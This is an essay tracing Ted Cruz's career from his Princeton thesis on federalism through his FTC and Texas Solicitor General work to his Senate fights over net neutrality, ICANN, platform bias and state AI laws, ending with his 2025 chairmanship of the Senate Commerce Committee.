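# Ted Cruz's career and technology policy, from Texas Solicitor General to Senate Commerce chair

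## Education, the Federal Trade Commission and the Texas Solicitor General's office, 1988–2008

Ted Cruz is a Republican senator from Texas and the chair of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (the Senate Commerce Committee), which handles most federal bills on technology, telecommunications, transport and consumer protection. He trained as a lawyer and spent much of his early career in government legal jobs. He entered the Senate in January 2013 and became chair in January 2025. Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, as OPB reported in *6 PNW lawmakers could gain powerful positions as Democrats flip Congress* (2026). The majority party picks the chairs, so a Democrat should replace Cruz in January 2027.

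A committee's chair leads the majority party's members and decides which bills get a hearing and which bills and nominees come to a vote. The ranking member leads the minority party's members and doesn't have that power. In November 2026, for example, every Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee signed a letter asking Cruz to hold off on a nominee to the Federal Communications Commission, but he kept her on the agenda, as Neenan (2026) reported in *Cruz not Swayed by Calls to Drop Thumann Nomination from Wednesday Markup*. The ranking member does have some leverage over investigations, because the Commerce chair generally needs either the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*.

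Much of Cruz's legal work concerned federalism, the division of power between the US federal government and the states. The Constitution lists the powers of Congress, and the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people any powers the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate trade among the states. Courts also read the clause to bar states from discriminating against trade from other states or burdening it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law, a rule known as the "dormant" Commerce Clause. Where Congress does legislate, federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which is called preemption.

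How much power the Tenth Amendment leaves to the states therefore depends a good deal on how broadly one reads the Commerce Clause. A lawyer can defend the states against the federal government in one case and object to state barriers to trade in another without obviously contradicting himself. Cruz had done both before he turned forty, long before he tried to block state AI laws.

### Princeton, Harvard and the clerkships

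Cruz studied public policy at Princeton from 1988 to 1992. His roommate and debate partner, David Panton, told The Daily Princetonian (2015) that Cruz was already thinking about his senior thesis as a 17-year-old freshman. Cruz wrote it under Robert George, a conservative legal philosopher whom he described to The Daily Princetonian (2017) as a friend and mentor. *Clipping the Wings of Angels* is about the Tenth Amendment and the Ninth, which says that listing some rights in the Constitution does not deny others that the people keep. The title refers to James Madison's remark that if angels governed men, government would need no controls.

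According to a Princeton politics student who read the thesis for Nassau Weekly, a campus paper, Cruz argued that judges should read the Constitution as its drafters and ratifiers meant it. He held that individuals have rights, which are spheres that others may not invade, while governments have only powers, which are grants of authority to command people for particular ends. In his view, the list of federal powers is the main protection for liberty, because the federal government has no power that is not on it. The two amendments repeat that presumption as a safeguard.

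The last chapter blamed the courts for abandoning the principle that the federal government has only the powers listed in the Constitution. The Supreme Court had called the Tenth Amendment a mere truism in *United States v. Darby* (1941), and in Cruz's view judges had "killed the Tenth." He thought they had revived the Ninth Amendment for the wrong purpose, as a source of new rights to impose on legislatures. *Darby* also upheld a federal wage and hours law under the Commerce Clause, so the 21-year-old Cruz was objecting to one of the decisions that gave Congress its wide modern power over the economy.

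Cruz objected even to *National League of Cities v. Usery* (1976), in which the Court ruled for the states on the same wage law. According to History News Network's *Senator Cruz, You're No James Madison*, he complained that by weighing state interests against federal ones at all, the justices had already given up the idea of enumerated powers. The essay also points out that Madison distrusted the states, wanted Congress to have a veto over their laws, and opposed adding the word "expressly" to the Tenth Amendment because he thought a workable government needed implied powers. This weakens Cruz's use of Madison as a champion of states' rights more than it weakens his narrower point that a list of powers is pointless if nothing falls outside it. The Nassau Weekly reviewer criticized Cruz for giving the case law little space and never really arguing against *Darby*.

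Cruz graduated from Harvard Law School in 1995. While there, he worked as a research assistant to David Shapiro, a professor who was writing a book on federalism. In the school's later profile of Cruz, *U.S. Senate candidate Ted Cruz calls for a "return to the framers'"*, Shapiro remembered him as bright, personable and politically well to Shapiro's right.

Cruz then clerked for J. Michael Luttig of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit and, in 1996–97, for Chief Justice William Rehnquist. Rehnquist had written the *Usery* opinion and was leading a revival of limits on federal power. During Cruz's year at the Court, the justices decided *Printz v. United States*, which barred Congress from ordering state officers to carry out a federal program. Lawyers call such orders "commandeering", and Cruz used the idea a decade later.

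After a period in private practice, Cruz advised George W. Bush's 2000 presidential campaign, worked on the Florida recount litigation and served briefly as an associate deputy attorney general at the Justice Department.

### The Federal Trade Commission, 2001–2003

From June 2001 to the end of January 2003, Cruz was director of the Office of Policy Planning at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. The FTC's notice of his departure lists three task forces that he chaired. The State Action Task Force studied a doctrine under which federal antitrust law does not apply to restraints that a state itself imposes. The Noerr-Pennington Task Force studied another doctrine, which protects businesses from antitrust liability when they lobby the government. Under the two doctrines, a company that persuades a state to shut out its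 rivals is fairly safe from an antitrust suit. The Internet Task Force, which the agency formed in August 2001, examined how this protection affected online sellers.

On a panel that October, which the Federalist Society published as *Government* (2001), Cruz said that barriers to online trade were going up in the states with hardly anyone noticing. He supposed that most people in the room saw the Internet as a libertarian utopia. He blamed the barriers on middlemen, who take a cut for bringing buyers and sellers together. The Internet could do the same job for much less, and the middlemen had two ways to fight back. They could organize a boycott, as a group of Chrysler dealers had threatened to do over a rival who sold cars cheaply online. Antitrust law covers boycotts of that kind, and the FTC had brought a case in 1998. Or they could get an existing state regulator to apply old licensing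 rules to the newcomer.

The FTC could oppose the regulators through what it calls competition advocacy, which means sending lawyers and economists to argue for competition before other government bodies. This is a weak tool because those bodies can reject the FTC's arguments.

The fullest record of this work is a hearing on September 26, 2002, which the House Committee on Energy and Commerce published as *State Impediments to E-Commerce* (2002). Cruz's written testimony there, the *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2002), gave the Commission's views, but according to a footnote in it, his oral statement and answers represented his own views.

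The Commission wrote that state rules might favor local shops over online competitors, but for nearly every industry it discussed, it added that the rules might also protect consumers.

One of its examples was the sale of contact lenses in Connecticut. A company such as 1-800 Contacts ships sealed boxes of refill lenses, usually from one state, to customers across the country who already have prescriptions. It does not make or fit the lenses. Connecticut's Board of Examiners for Opticians was considering whether such a seller needed two state licenses, one as an optician and one as an optical establishment. Licensing is an ordinary cost of business for a shop in Hartford, but a mail-order firm could face the same requirement in every state it ships to.

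FTC staff filed a comment with the board in March 2002, after working with the Connecticut attorney general's office. They argued that licensing would raise prices without an offsetting health benefit. They also thought it could do harm, since people who pay more for lenses tend to wear each pair for longer than doctors advise. At the hearing, 1-800 Contacts cited a survey in which 57% of consumers said they would replace their lenses more often if they cost less. The company had a stake in that result, but it is plausible that lower prices would have this effect.

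Selling lenses online also had possible drawbacks. Buyers might see an eye doctor less often, and a state may struggle to police a seller with no premises there. Edolphus Towns of New York, the subcommittee's ranking member, asked what recourse a customer would have if the prescription was bad. The company's lawyer agreed that the concern was fair and said the company called the doctor about every order. But eye doctors also sell lenses, he said, so each call meant asking a competitor for permission to make a sale. By the company's count, optometrists in Texas failed to answer more than half the time.

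Cruz told the subcommittee about three other filings. The FTC and the Justice Department had written to North Carolina and Rhode Island opposing proposals to require a lawyer's physical presence at every real estate closing, citing evidence that closings without one could save a buyer up to $400. In Oklahoma, the Commission had filed a court brief in an online casket seller's challenge to a state law that let only licensed funeral directors sell caskets. The state board said it was defending the FTC's Funeral Rule, and the Commission replied that it had adopted the rule partly to open casket sales to competition. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2004.

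The agency worked through comment letters and court briefs, and it did not ask Congress to preempt state law in any of them. Other witnesses did ask for preemption. Robert Atkinson of the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, wanted uniform national standards for each industry. eBay's lawyer wanted a national standard as the default, with exceptions for states that could justify them. Towns complained that nobody had come to defend the states. The chairman, Cliff Stearns, replied that his staff had invited state legislators and attorneys general but could not get any to come.

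Cruz's remarks were bolder in tone than the Commission's text, but his positions were about as cautious. He described how the Horse Association of America lobbied local governments in 1919 to ban parked cars from public streets. But when a member asked how such barriers are removed, he said the Commission was still "very much in the evaluating mode" and that change often comes from "light being shined" on a rule's effect on consumers. Charles Bass of New Hampshire then asked whether Internet commerce is inherently interstate. Cruz said it is not interstate by definition, but at any real scale it tends to be interstate and often international. Bass concluded that only Congress could regulate it and yielded his time before Cruz could respond.

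In that exchange, Cruz accepted the factual premise that usually underlies arguments for national rules, but it would be a stretch to infer a position on preemption, because he was representing an agency that had not taken one.

The workshop he organized followed on October 8–10, 2002. It covered the ten industries listed in the FTC's press release, from car sales and mortgages to telemedicine and online legal services, and the agency said it wanted evidence from both supporters and critics of the state rules. The Constitution mattered most directly for wine. Many states barred wineries from shipping to customers' homes. Federal trial judges in Texas, North Carolina and Virginia had struck down such rules under the dormant Commerce Clause, while judges in Florida and Michigan had upheld them. The Supreme Court settled much of this in *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), ruling that Michigan and New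 York could not let their own wineries ship to consumers while restricting out-of-state wineries.

### Solicitor General of Texas, 2003–2008

A state solicitor general runs the state's appeals and argues its cases in the highest courts. Cruz told The Texas Tribune that he was at the FTC in 2002 when a call came "out of the blue" inviting him to interview for the Texas job. Greg Abbott, the incoming attorney general, wanted someone who would take a leading national role in arguing for strict construction, which means reading the Constitution narrowly and by its text. Cruz said the office looked for conservative fights to lead. Abbott asked him to stay for two and a half years, and he stayed for more than five.

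Cruz lost his first Supreme Court case as Texas solicitor general, *Frew v. Hawkins*, 9–0 in January 2004. Texas had settled a federal lawsuit over medical care for poor children under Medicaid, the health program that the federal government and the states fund together. State officials later resisted enforcement of the settlement, and Cruz argued that state sovereignty barred a federal court from holding Texas to terms that went beyond what federal law required. He later wrote that the justices "were ripping me limb from limb" at the argument, a line quoted in ABA Journal's *Cruz lost his first SCOTUS case 9-0 as Texas solicitor general*. The decision showed that even the Rehnquist Court would limit the states' rights argument by holding a state to a settlement it had signed in federal court.

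### Medellín v. Texas

Cruz made his name with the case he describes in his 2010 essay, *Defending U.S. Sovereignty, Separation of Powers, and Federalism in Medellín v. Texas*, a detailed account but an advocate's one. In 1993, members of a Houston gang raped and killed two teenage girls. José Medellín confessed in writing, and a jury convicted him and sentenced him to death. Medellín was a Mexican citizen who had lived most of his life in the United States. Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States ratified in 1969, the police should have told him that he could contact the Mexican consulate. They did not, and Texas never disputed this.

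Medellín's lawyers first raised the treaty four years after his conviction was upheld on appeal. That was too late, because under ordinary criminal procedure a defendant generally loses any claim not raised at trial. In 2004, the International Court of Justice (the World Court) ruled in *Avena*, a case brought by Mexico, that the United States must review the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans on death row, including Medellín.

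In 2005, shortly before the Supreme Court was to hear Medellín's appeal, President Bush signed a memorandum declaring that the United States would meet its obligations by having state courts give effect to the *Avena* decision. Medellín took the memorandum back to the Texas courts, and the Supreme Court dismissed his appeal without deciding it. Texas's highest criminal court then held that Bush had exceeded his authority. The Supreme Court took the case again, and Cruz argued against the president he had worked for.

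He made three arguments against the memorandum. First, he argued that it intruded on the powers of Congress. He said the Senate had approved the treaties on the understanding that they would not change existing American law and that nations would enforce them through diplomacy and the UN Security Council, so Bush was making law that the Senate had declined to make. Second, he argued that it intruded on the powers of the courts. The justices had recently refused to treat the World Court's reading of the treaty as binding on them, and he said a president could not tell lower courts to do otherwise. Third, he argued that it violated federalism because it commandeered state judges, ordering them to reopen finished cases and ignore state law.

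Cruz also argued that the United States had signed dozens of treaties with vague promises, such as respect for human dignity, and that if Bush could do this, a later president could use one against state laws on the environment, marriage or lawsuits. He described himself as a defender of a strong executive, "but not an executive who can do this."

In March 2008 Texas won 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Avena* created an obligation for the United States under international law but was not in itself federal law that could preempt Texas's limits on repeated appeals by prisoners. He added that the president could not make it federal law on his own, because that power belongs to Congress. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, thought the treaties already bound American judges, since the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land. About ninety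 countries had also backed Medellín. Cruz replied in the essay that none of them enforced World Court rulings in their own courts. Texas executed Medellín that August, after Cruz had left office, and Cruz later used the case in his campaigns.

His essay presents the decision as a victory for federalism, and Texas did keep its rule. But the majority relied on the separation of powers within the federal government and did not adopt the commandeering argument. The ruling prevents a president acting alone from overriding state law on the strength of a treaty like this one. Congress could still have passed a statute to carry out *Avena*, and Texas courts would then have had to treat it like any other federal law. Cruz seems to have sometimes seen the case this way too. In 2012 he told Harvard Law School that it raised questions about the separation of powers and unchecked executive authority.

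### The Supreme Court record

Cruz argued before the Supreme Court nine times. In his 2010 essay, he counted eight arguments, all made for Texas while he was solicitor general. The ninth came in 2011, when he was in private practice and represented the French manufacturer SEB in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a patent dispute over a deep fryer.

| Case | Subject | Result for Cruz's side |
|---|---|---|
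| *Frew v. Hawkins* (2004) | Medicaid settlement | Lost 9–0 |
| *Dretke v. Haley* (2004) | Excessive sentence for stealing a calculator | Ruling against Texas set aside, case sent back |
| *Medellín v. Dretke* (2005) | Consular rights | Dismissed without a decision |
| *LULAC v. Perry* (2006) | Texas congressional map | Most of the map upheld, one district struck down |
| *Smith v. Texas* (2007) | Jury instructions in a death penalty case | Lost 5–4 |
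| *Panetti v. Quarterman* (2007) | Execution of a mentally ill prisoner | Lost 5–4 |
| *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) | World Court ruling and Bush's memorandum | Won 6–3 |
| *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008) | Death penalty for child rape, with Texas supporting Louisiana | Lost 5–4 |
| *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) | Patent infringement | Won 8–1 |

One common count gives Cruz five wins and four losses at the Supreme Court. The Texas Tribune counted two clear wins, four losses and three less clear results. The counts differ on *Haley*, the first Medellín case and the redistricting case. Texas avoided defeat in the first two and kept most of its map in the third, so a generous count can include all three as wins. The Tribune's count is more informative because the Court did not decide one of the three cases.

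Cruz worked on the cases about the Pledge of Allegiance and the Ten Commandments monument at the Texas Capitol but argued neither, although Harvard Law School's profile lists both among his winning arguments. In the Pledge case he wrote a brief on behalf of all fifty states, and Abbott argued the monument case.

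## Election to the Senate, the 2016 presidential run and early technology fights, 2012–2022

Cruz left the solicitor general's office in 2008 for private practice, and in 2011 he entered the race for the US Senate seat that Kay Bailey Hutchison was giving up. He had never held elective office, and polls early that year put him at 3%. Lieutenant Governor David Dewhurst was the favorite. Many of the state's trade associations supported him, and he put millions of dollars of his own money into the campaign.

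Dewhurst led Cruz 44.6% to 34.2% in the May 2012 Republican primary. Texas requires a majority, so they went to a runoff on July 31, which Cruz won 56.8% to 43.2%. About 295,000 fewer people voted in the runoff than in the primary, yet Cruz gained 151,000 votes while Dewhurst lost 148,000. Between the two rounds, national groups such as the Club for Growth, which backs candidates who favor low taxes and spending, spent millions of dollars to help Cruz. Activists from the Tea Party, a conservative movement against federal spending and power, campaigned for him. In November he beat the Democrat, Paul Sadler, 56.5% to 40.6%. One set of federal filings lists $9.1 million in receipts for Cruz's campaign and $139,000 for Sadler's.

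Cruz had no voting record, so he ran on his court cases. The Texas Tribune (2012) reported that he mentioned the Supreme Court in nearly every speech and rarely left out *Medellín v. Texas*. He seldom brought up the Medicaid case he had lost, or the calculator case, in which he had conceded that prosecutors erred but argued against freeing the prisoner. He told audiences that "we" had won the Ten Commandments and Pledge of Allegiance cases, and critics accused him of taking too much credit, although he had argued the Ten Commandments case in a lower court.

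Dewhurst replied that there is a difference between a debater and a fighter. His campaign also criticized Cruz's work on *Kennedy v. Louisiana*, the child rape case, because no brief in it, including Cruz's, had mentioned that Congress allowed the death penalty for that crime under military law. Cruz said everyone in the case had missed the military law and that the Court had refused a rehearing when Louisiana raised it.

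Cruz became nationally known in his first year in office. In September 2013 he spoke on the Senate floor for 21 hours against funding the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. House Republicans made defunding the law a condition of passing the annual spending bills, Senate Democrats refused, and much of the federal government closed for 16 days. The shutdown ended with the law still funded. Many Republican senators blamed Cruz for a fight they thought the party could not win, while he blamed the Democrats for refusing to negotiate.

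### Net neutrality and internet taxes

Net neutrality rules require internet providers to treat traffic equally, so a company like Comcast can't block a website or charge it for faster delivery. On November 10, 2014, Obama asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to adopt strict rules by classifying broadband as a utility-like service under a 1934 law written for telephone companies. The same day, Cruz called net neutrality "Obamacare for the Internet". In a statement printed in The Washington Times (2014), he said it would put the government in charge of prices, terms of service and the kinds of products companies could offer online.

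Techdirt (2014), a technology news site, answered that none of this was accurate. The proposal would stop anyone, including internet providers, from blocking products and services, and the government would not choose them. Providers had a different objection. According to Fortune (2014), they argued that someone has to pay for the extra capacity that heavy users such as Netflix need, and that if Netflix doesn't, consumers will.

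Cruz had a point about prices, because the 1934 law lets the FCC judge whether a carrier's rates are reasonable. When the FCC adopted the rules in February 2015, it promised not to use that power, but a later commission could have done so. His claim about the government choosing products had much less support. The FCC repealed the rules in 2017, under a Republican majority. It also tried to stop states from writing their own, but a federal appeals court struck down that part of the repeal in 2019.

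Cruz explained his view more fully in a 2014 Washington Post op-ed, *Regulating the Internet threatens entrepreneurial freedom*. He asked whether the Postal Service or Facebook and Twitter were more innovative, and whether city taxi commissions served consumers better than Uber and Lyft. He also praised the activists who had stopped two federal online piracy bills in 2012, saying the bills threatened free speech. Techdirt pointed out that the same activists were by then fighting for net neutrality.

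The part of the op-ed on taxes matters more for his later position on the states. Congress was considering a bill to let states make out-of-state online sellers collect sales tax. In 1992, the Supreme Court had ruled that the dormant Commerce Clause barred states from requiring this of sellers with no physical presence there. Cruz called the bill a massive new tax, although buyers generally owed the tax already and mostly didn't pay it. His better argument was that a small seller would have to track more than 9,600 state and local tax jurisdictions and answer to "distant governments over whom they have no control". The FTC had raised a similar concern in 2002 about a contact lens company needing licenses in state after state.

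He also wanted Congress to make permanent a 1998 ban on state and local taxes on internet access. He was asking for federal preemption of state law to protect a young industry, eleven years before the AI moratorium. Congress made the ban permanent in 2016. It is a narrow precedent because it barred only one kind of tax and did not affect state consumer protection laws. The states won the dispute over sales tax in 2018, when the Supreme Court overruled its 1992 decision.

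### The presidential campaign and Cambridge Analytica

Cruz announced his run for president on March 23, 2015. He won the Iowa caucuses in February 2016 and finished with 11 states, the second-best result in the Republican field. He withdrew on May 3 after losing Indiana to Donald Trump.

His campaign paid about $5.8 million to Cambridge Analytica, a data firm whose main investor, Robert Mercer, was also a major donor to groups supporting Cruz. The firm offered to sort voters by personality as well as by age, income or voting history. It used five traits that psychologists commonly measure: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, had paid people to take a personality quiz through a Facebook app, which also collected data about their friends. He compared the quiz scores with what people had "liked" on Facebook, which let him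 estimate the traits of people who never took the quiz. The firm matched these estimates to voter files so that the campaign could vary its message by personality. Alexander Nix, the firm's chief executive, gave the example of gun-rights messages, which might show a burglar breaking a window to an anxious voter and a father and son out hunting to a more traditional one.

The Guardian reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had built its profiles on Facebook data taken without most users' knowledge. Cruz's campaign said it understood that the firm had obtained the data legally. Facebook later estimated that the app used to collect the data had accessed information on up to 87 million people, and in 2019 the FTC found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived users.

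The profiling probably didn't help much. The campaign credited it in late 2015, when Cruz was rising in the polls. But former aides told The New York Times in 2017 that in an early test in Oklahoma, more than half of the voters the firm had identified as Cruz supporters preferred someone else, and that the campaign dropped the firm's data after the South Carolina primary. The technique can work in other settings. The psychologist Sandra Matz and her colleagues found in 2017 that Facebook users bought more from beauty advertisements matched to their personality than from mismatched ones. But buying cosmetics is very different from choosing a president, and nobody has published a controlled test of the Cruz profiles. Cruz's result in Iowa doesn't show whether the profiling worked either, because he also had a large volunteer organization there.

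### ICANN and the endorsement of Trump

Cruz avoided attacking Trump for most of 2015, but this ended when the race narrowed to the two of them. Trump called him "Lyin' Ted", mocked the appearance of Cruz's wife and repeated a false story linking Cruz's father to the Kennedy assassination. Cruz called Trump a pathological liar and "utterly amoral". At the party's convention in July 2016, delegates booed Cruz after he told Republicans to vote their conscience and did not endorse Trump.

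That September he was fighting the Obama administration over the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit that coordinates web addresses. ICANN handles changes to the master list of endings such as ".com" and ".uk". Under a contract with the Commerce Department, US officials checked each change before it took effect. The administration planned to let the contract expire on September 30 and leave ICANN answerable to a mix of companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments.

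Cruz thought this would give Russia, China and Iran a route to censorship. In *Obama Should Not Put Free Speech on Internet at Risk* (2016), he and Representative Sean Duffy wrote that another country in America's position could have used its power to cut off websites. He also argued that the First Amendment restrains the US government but not a private body like ICANN. On September 14 he chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on the plan and warned Commerce officials that they risked up to two years in prison. He said they had broken a congressional ban on spending money on the transition, according to CircleID (2016).

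Lawrence Strickling, the official in charge of the transition, told Cruz that blocking it would be a gift to Russia. Penny Pritzker, the commerce secretary, explained the reasoning in an interview summarized in the Benton Institute's *Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker explains why Sen Ted Cruz is wrong*. In 2012, Russia, China and other countries had cited the American role as grounds for moving control to the United Nations, so giving up the role would weaken their case. CircleID's *Berners-Lee* (2016) reported a technical objection from Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and Daniel Weitzner. They said ICANN has no power over what individuals say online, since it manages names and other companies store and carry the content.

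Congress did not block the transition, and a federal judge refused a request from Texas and three other states to stop it. The contract expired on schedule. The best evidence since then favors Cruz's opponents. When Ukraine asked ICANN to disable Russia's web domains after the 2022 invasion, ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral. This was the sort of test Cruz had worried about, though one refusal doesn't prove that ICANN would resist every government.

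The dispute also helped Cruz reconcile with Trump, whose campaign came out against the transition on September 21. Cruz endorsed Trump two days later and listed the issue among his reasons, in a passage that Romano (2016) quotes with approval in *How stopping the Internet giveaway helped unite Trump, Cruz and GOP*. Cruz also cited judicial appointments and his earlier pledge to support the party's nominee. ICANN was probably not the main reason, since Republican voters had been unhappy with his convention speech and he faced reelection in 2018.

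### "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"

On November 30, 2016, three weeks after Trump's election, Cruz chaired what he called the first congressional hearing on AI, in the Commerce subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness. His opening statement, included in his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, was mostly optimistic. He compared AI to the assembly line, aviation and the internet, and said it could help doctors catch diseases earlier. He cited a forecast by the consulting firm Accenture that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035. He also said Congress would need to consider privacy, and warned that losing the lead in AI to China, Russia or others could harm national security. He proposed no regulation and did not mention state law.

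Four of the five witnesses Cruz had invited appeared, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016). They were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University, Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Greg Brockman, a cofounder of OpenAI, then a year-old nonprofit.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman asked for a larger federal role. He called for more money for basic research, which he said companies were publishing openly, and for government contests like the one that had started the self-driving car industry. He also wanted the government to monitor the field and forecast when important applications would arrive. He wrote that developers should build safety into AI from the start, rather than add it as an afterthought, as had happened with internet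 security.

Cruz asked about the dangers of AI partly as a joke. "Does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" he said, as quoted by Route Fifty (2016), referring to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. He also asked whether Elon Musk was right to compare building AI to "summoning the demon". Horvitz said nothing like Skynet was close to possible, and Moore called the systems of the day "idiot savants", but the witnesses agreed that work on safety should begin at once. Brockman estimated that general AI was "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). The witnesses spent more time on nearer problems, such as who is liable when an AI system makes a mistake and how to keep bias in data from affecting important decisions.

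The hearing's tone was bipartisan, which Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) called its only pleasant surprise. The race with China and the comparison of AI to the internet, two of Cruz's later themes, already came up there. He eventually turned the internet comparison into an argument about how to regulate AI.

### The alliance with Trump and the censorship hearings, 2018–2022

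In October 2018 Trump held a rally for Cruz in Houston, and Cruz won reelection by less than three points over the Democrat Beto O'Rourke. Cruz voted to acquit Trump in both impeachment trials. In December 2020, when Texas asked the Supreme Court to set aside the presidential results in four other states, he agreed to argue the case at Trump's request. Texas claimed that officials and judges in those states had changed election rules that the Constitution leaves to state legislatures. Even so, it was a strange case for a defender of state sovereignty to take. The Court refused to hear it because Texas had no legal interest in how other states run their elections.

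On January 6, 2021, Cruz objected to Arizona's electoral votes. After rioters stormed the Capitol, he still voted against accepting the results from Arizona and Pennsylvania. He said he wanted a ten-day audit to restore public trust. His critics said that courts had already rejected the fraud claims and that he was lending them credibility.

In the same years he turned against the technology companies he had praised in 2014. The Senate called Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to testify in April 2018 because of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Cruz, whose campaign had been a client of Cambridge Analytica, asked him whether Facebook suppressed conservatives. Cruz chaired two hearings on the subject in 2019, one about social media and one about Google. In October 2020, after Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Joe Biden's son, he asked Twitter's chief executive,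 Jack Dorsey, "who the hell elected you" to decide what the press could report. Dorsey said Twitter had made a mistake and had changed its policy.

Cruz's main target was Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post and over good-faith decisions to remove posts. He argued that Congress had granted this protection in return for neutrality, so a company that takes sides should lose it. The law contains no such condition, and Ron Wyden, the Democratic senator who helped write it, has said he never intended one. Cruz also proposed using antitrust and fraud law. In July 2019, he and Senator Josh Hawley asked the FTC to investigate how the platforms chose what to show.

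The evidence of bias was mostly anecdotal. In 2021, Paul Barrett and Grant Sims of New York University found no sign of a systematic effort against conservatives, and Twitter's own researchers reported that its algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries they studied. Neither finding rules out unfair treatment in particular cases. Cruz answered that outsiders had only anecdotes because the companies kept the data to themselves.

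By then he wanted the government to stay out of how Comcast handled traffic but to pressure Facebook over how it handled posts. The complaint in both cases was that a powerful private company could decide what people saw. He could defend the difference on Section 230, because limiting it would only remove a special legal protection, while net neutrality gave regulators new powers. That defense doesn't cover the FTC investigation, which would have had a federal agency examining editorial choices. In December 2022 he kept to Section 230, leading a group of Republican lawmakers in a Supreme Court brief in *Gonzalez v. Google* that argued lower courts had read the law too broadly. The Court decided the case the following May without ruling on that question.

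## Ranking member, then chair: the attempt to stop state AI laws, 2023 to July 2025

Cruz became ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2023, after Roger Wicker of Mississippi became the top Republican on the Armed Services Committee. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, chaired the Commerce Committee, and her side held 14 of its 27 seats.

As ranking member, Cruz couldn't schedule committee votes, but he could delay them. Before the committee took up a batch of AI bills on July 31, 2024, he filed dozens of amendments, which could have used up hours of other senators' time, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). He could also delay bills on the Senate floor, where minor bills usually pass only if no senator objects. At a 2025 hearing, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cantwell complained that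 seven AI bills had stalled at the end of the previous session because Cruz wasn't ready to negotiate.

One of them was the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. It would have written into law the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created to test advanced models, and told it to develop voluntary guidelines. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) approved the bill by voice vote. It also voted 19–7 for a bill to give researchers shared computing power and data. Cruz did win some amendments, including one that told the president to stop federal agencies from advising that AI systems be "designed in an equitable way", according to Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances*.

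Cruz explained his objections that day in a Senate Commerce Committee statement, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He argued that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the technology's dangers, then place former employees in government to write rules that keep out smaller competitors, a form of regulatory capture. He called the existential dangers "all theoretical" and wanted Congress to pass only "incremental and targeted" bills. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the institute bill that week, which fits his account. But voluntary guidelines seem unlikely to keep a startup out of the market unless they later become mandatory.

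He also opposed a bipartisan data privacy bill, even though it would have replaced many state privacy laws with one national standard. He thought it gave too much power to the FTC and to lawyers bringing private suits.

### Biden's AI policy and the foreign influence letter

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that told agencies to write AI guidance and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Cruz attacked the order in a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland on November 21, 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that it set out a plan for the government to determine what content Americans could see and share, and cited federal guidance that listed misinformation and hate speech among the risks of AI. His claim was an exaggeration, since the order gave no agency the power to remove content.

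Cruz also wrote that when people warn about AI safety, they mean disinformation, bias and harm to the environment. He cited an international scientific report, but it also discussed cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.

The letter asked the Justice Department about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit that researches AI policy. The Foreign Agents Registration Act generally requires people to register if they do political work in the United States for a foreign government or organization. Cruz argued that GovAI should have registered because its staff had lobbied officials in Washington, commented on federal AI policy and organized a San Francisco conference with the British government's AI Safety Institute. GovAI answered that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate if required, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands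 probe into European influence* (2024).

Cruz cited GovAI's annual report as evidence of the lobbying, but he did not show that any government had directed or paid for it. His better legal point was that a foreign nonprofit can itself be the "foreign principal", and that the law's exemption for academic work doesn't cover political advocacy.

### Taking the chair

Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, and Cruz became chair in January 2025. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Designated Chairman of Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*, he said the committee had jurisdiction over 40% of the American economy. He listed wireless spectrum, space exploration, transportation safety and college sports as priorities, but not AI.

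Cruz said on his podcast that the power to "decide what bills get marked up and what bills don't" made the chairmanship "qualitatively different" from his old job, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Thune Hands Cruz Chairman's Gavel at Senate Commerce Committee* (2025). In the same episode, he said Democrats wanted a European-style system in which companies would need federal approval for any innovation in AI. Brian Schatz, a Democrat on the committee, denied in May that anyone on his side was proposing this. The closest Senate proposal was a plan to license advanced models, described in Roll Call's *Tech policy likely set for changes after election*. One of its two sponsors was Josh Hawley, a Republican.

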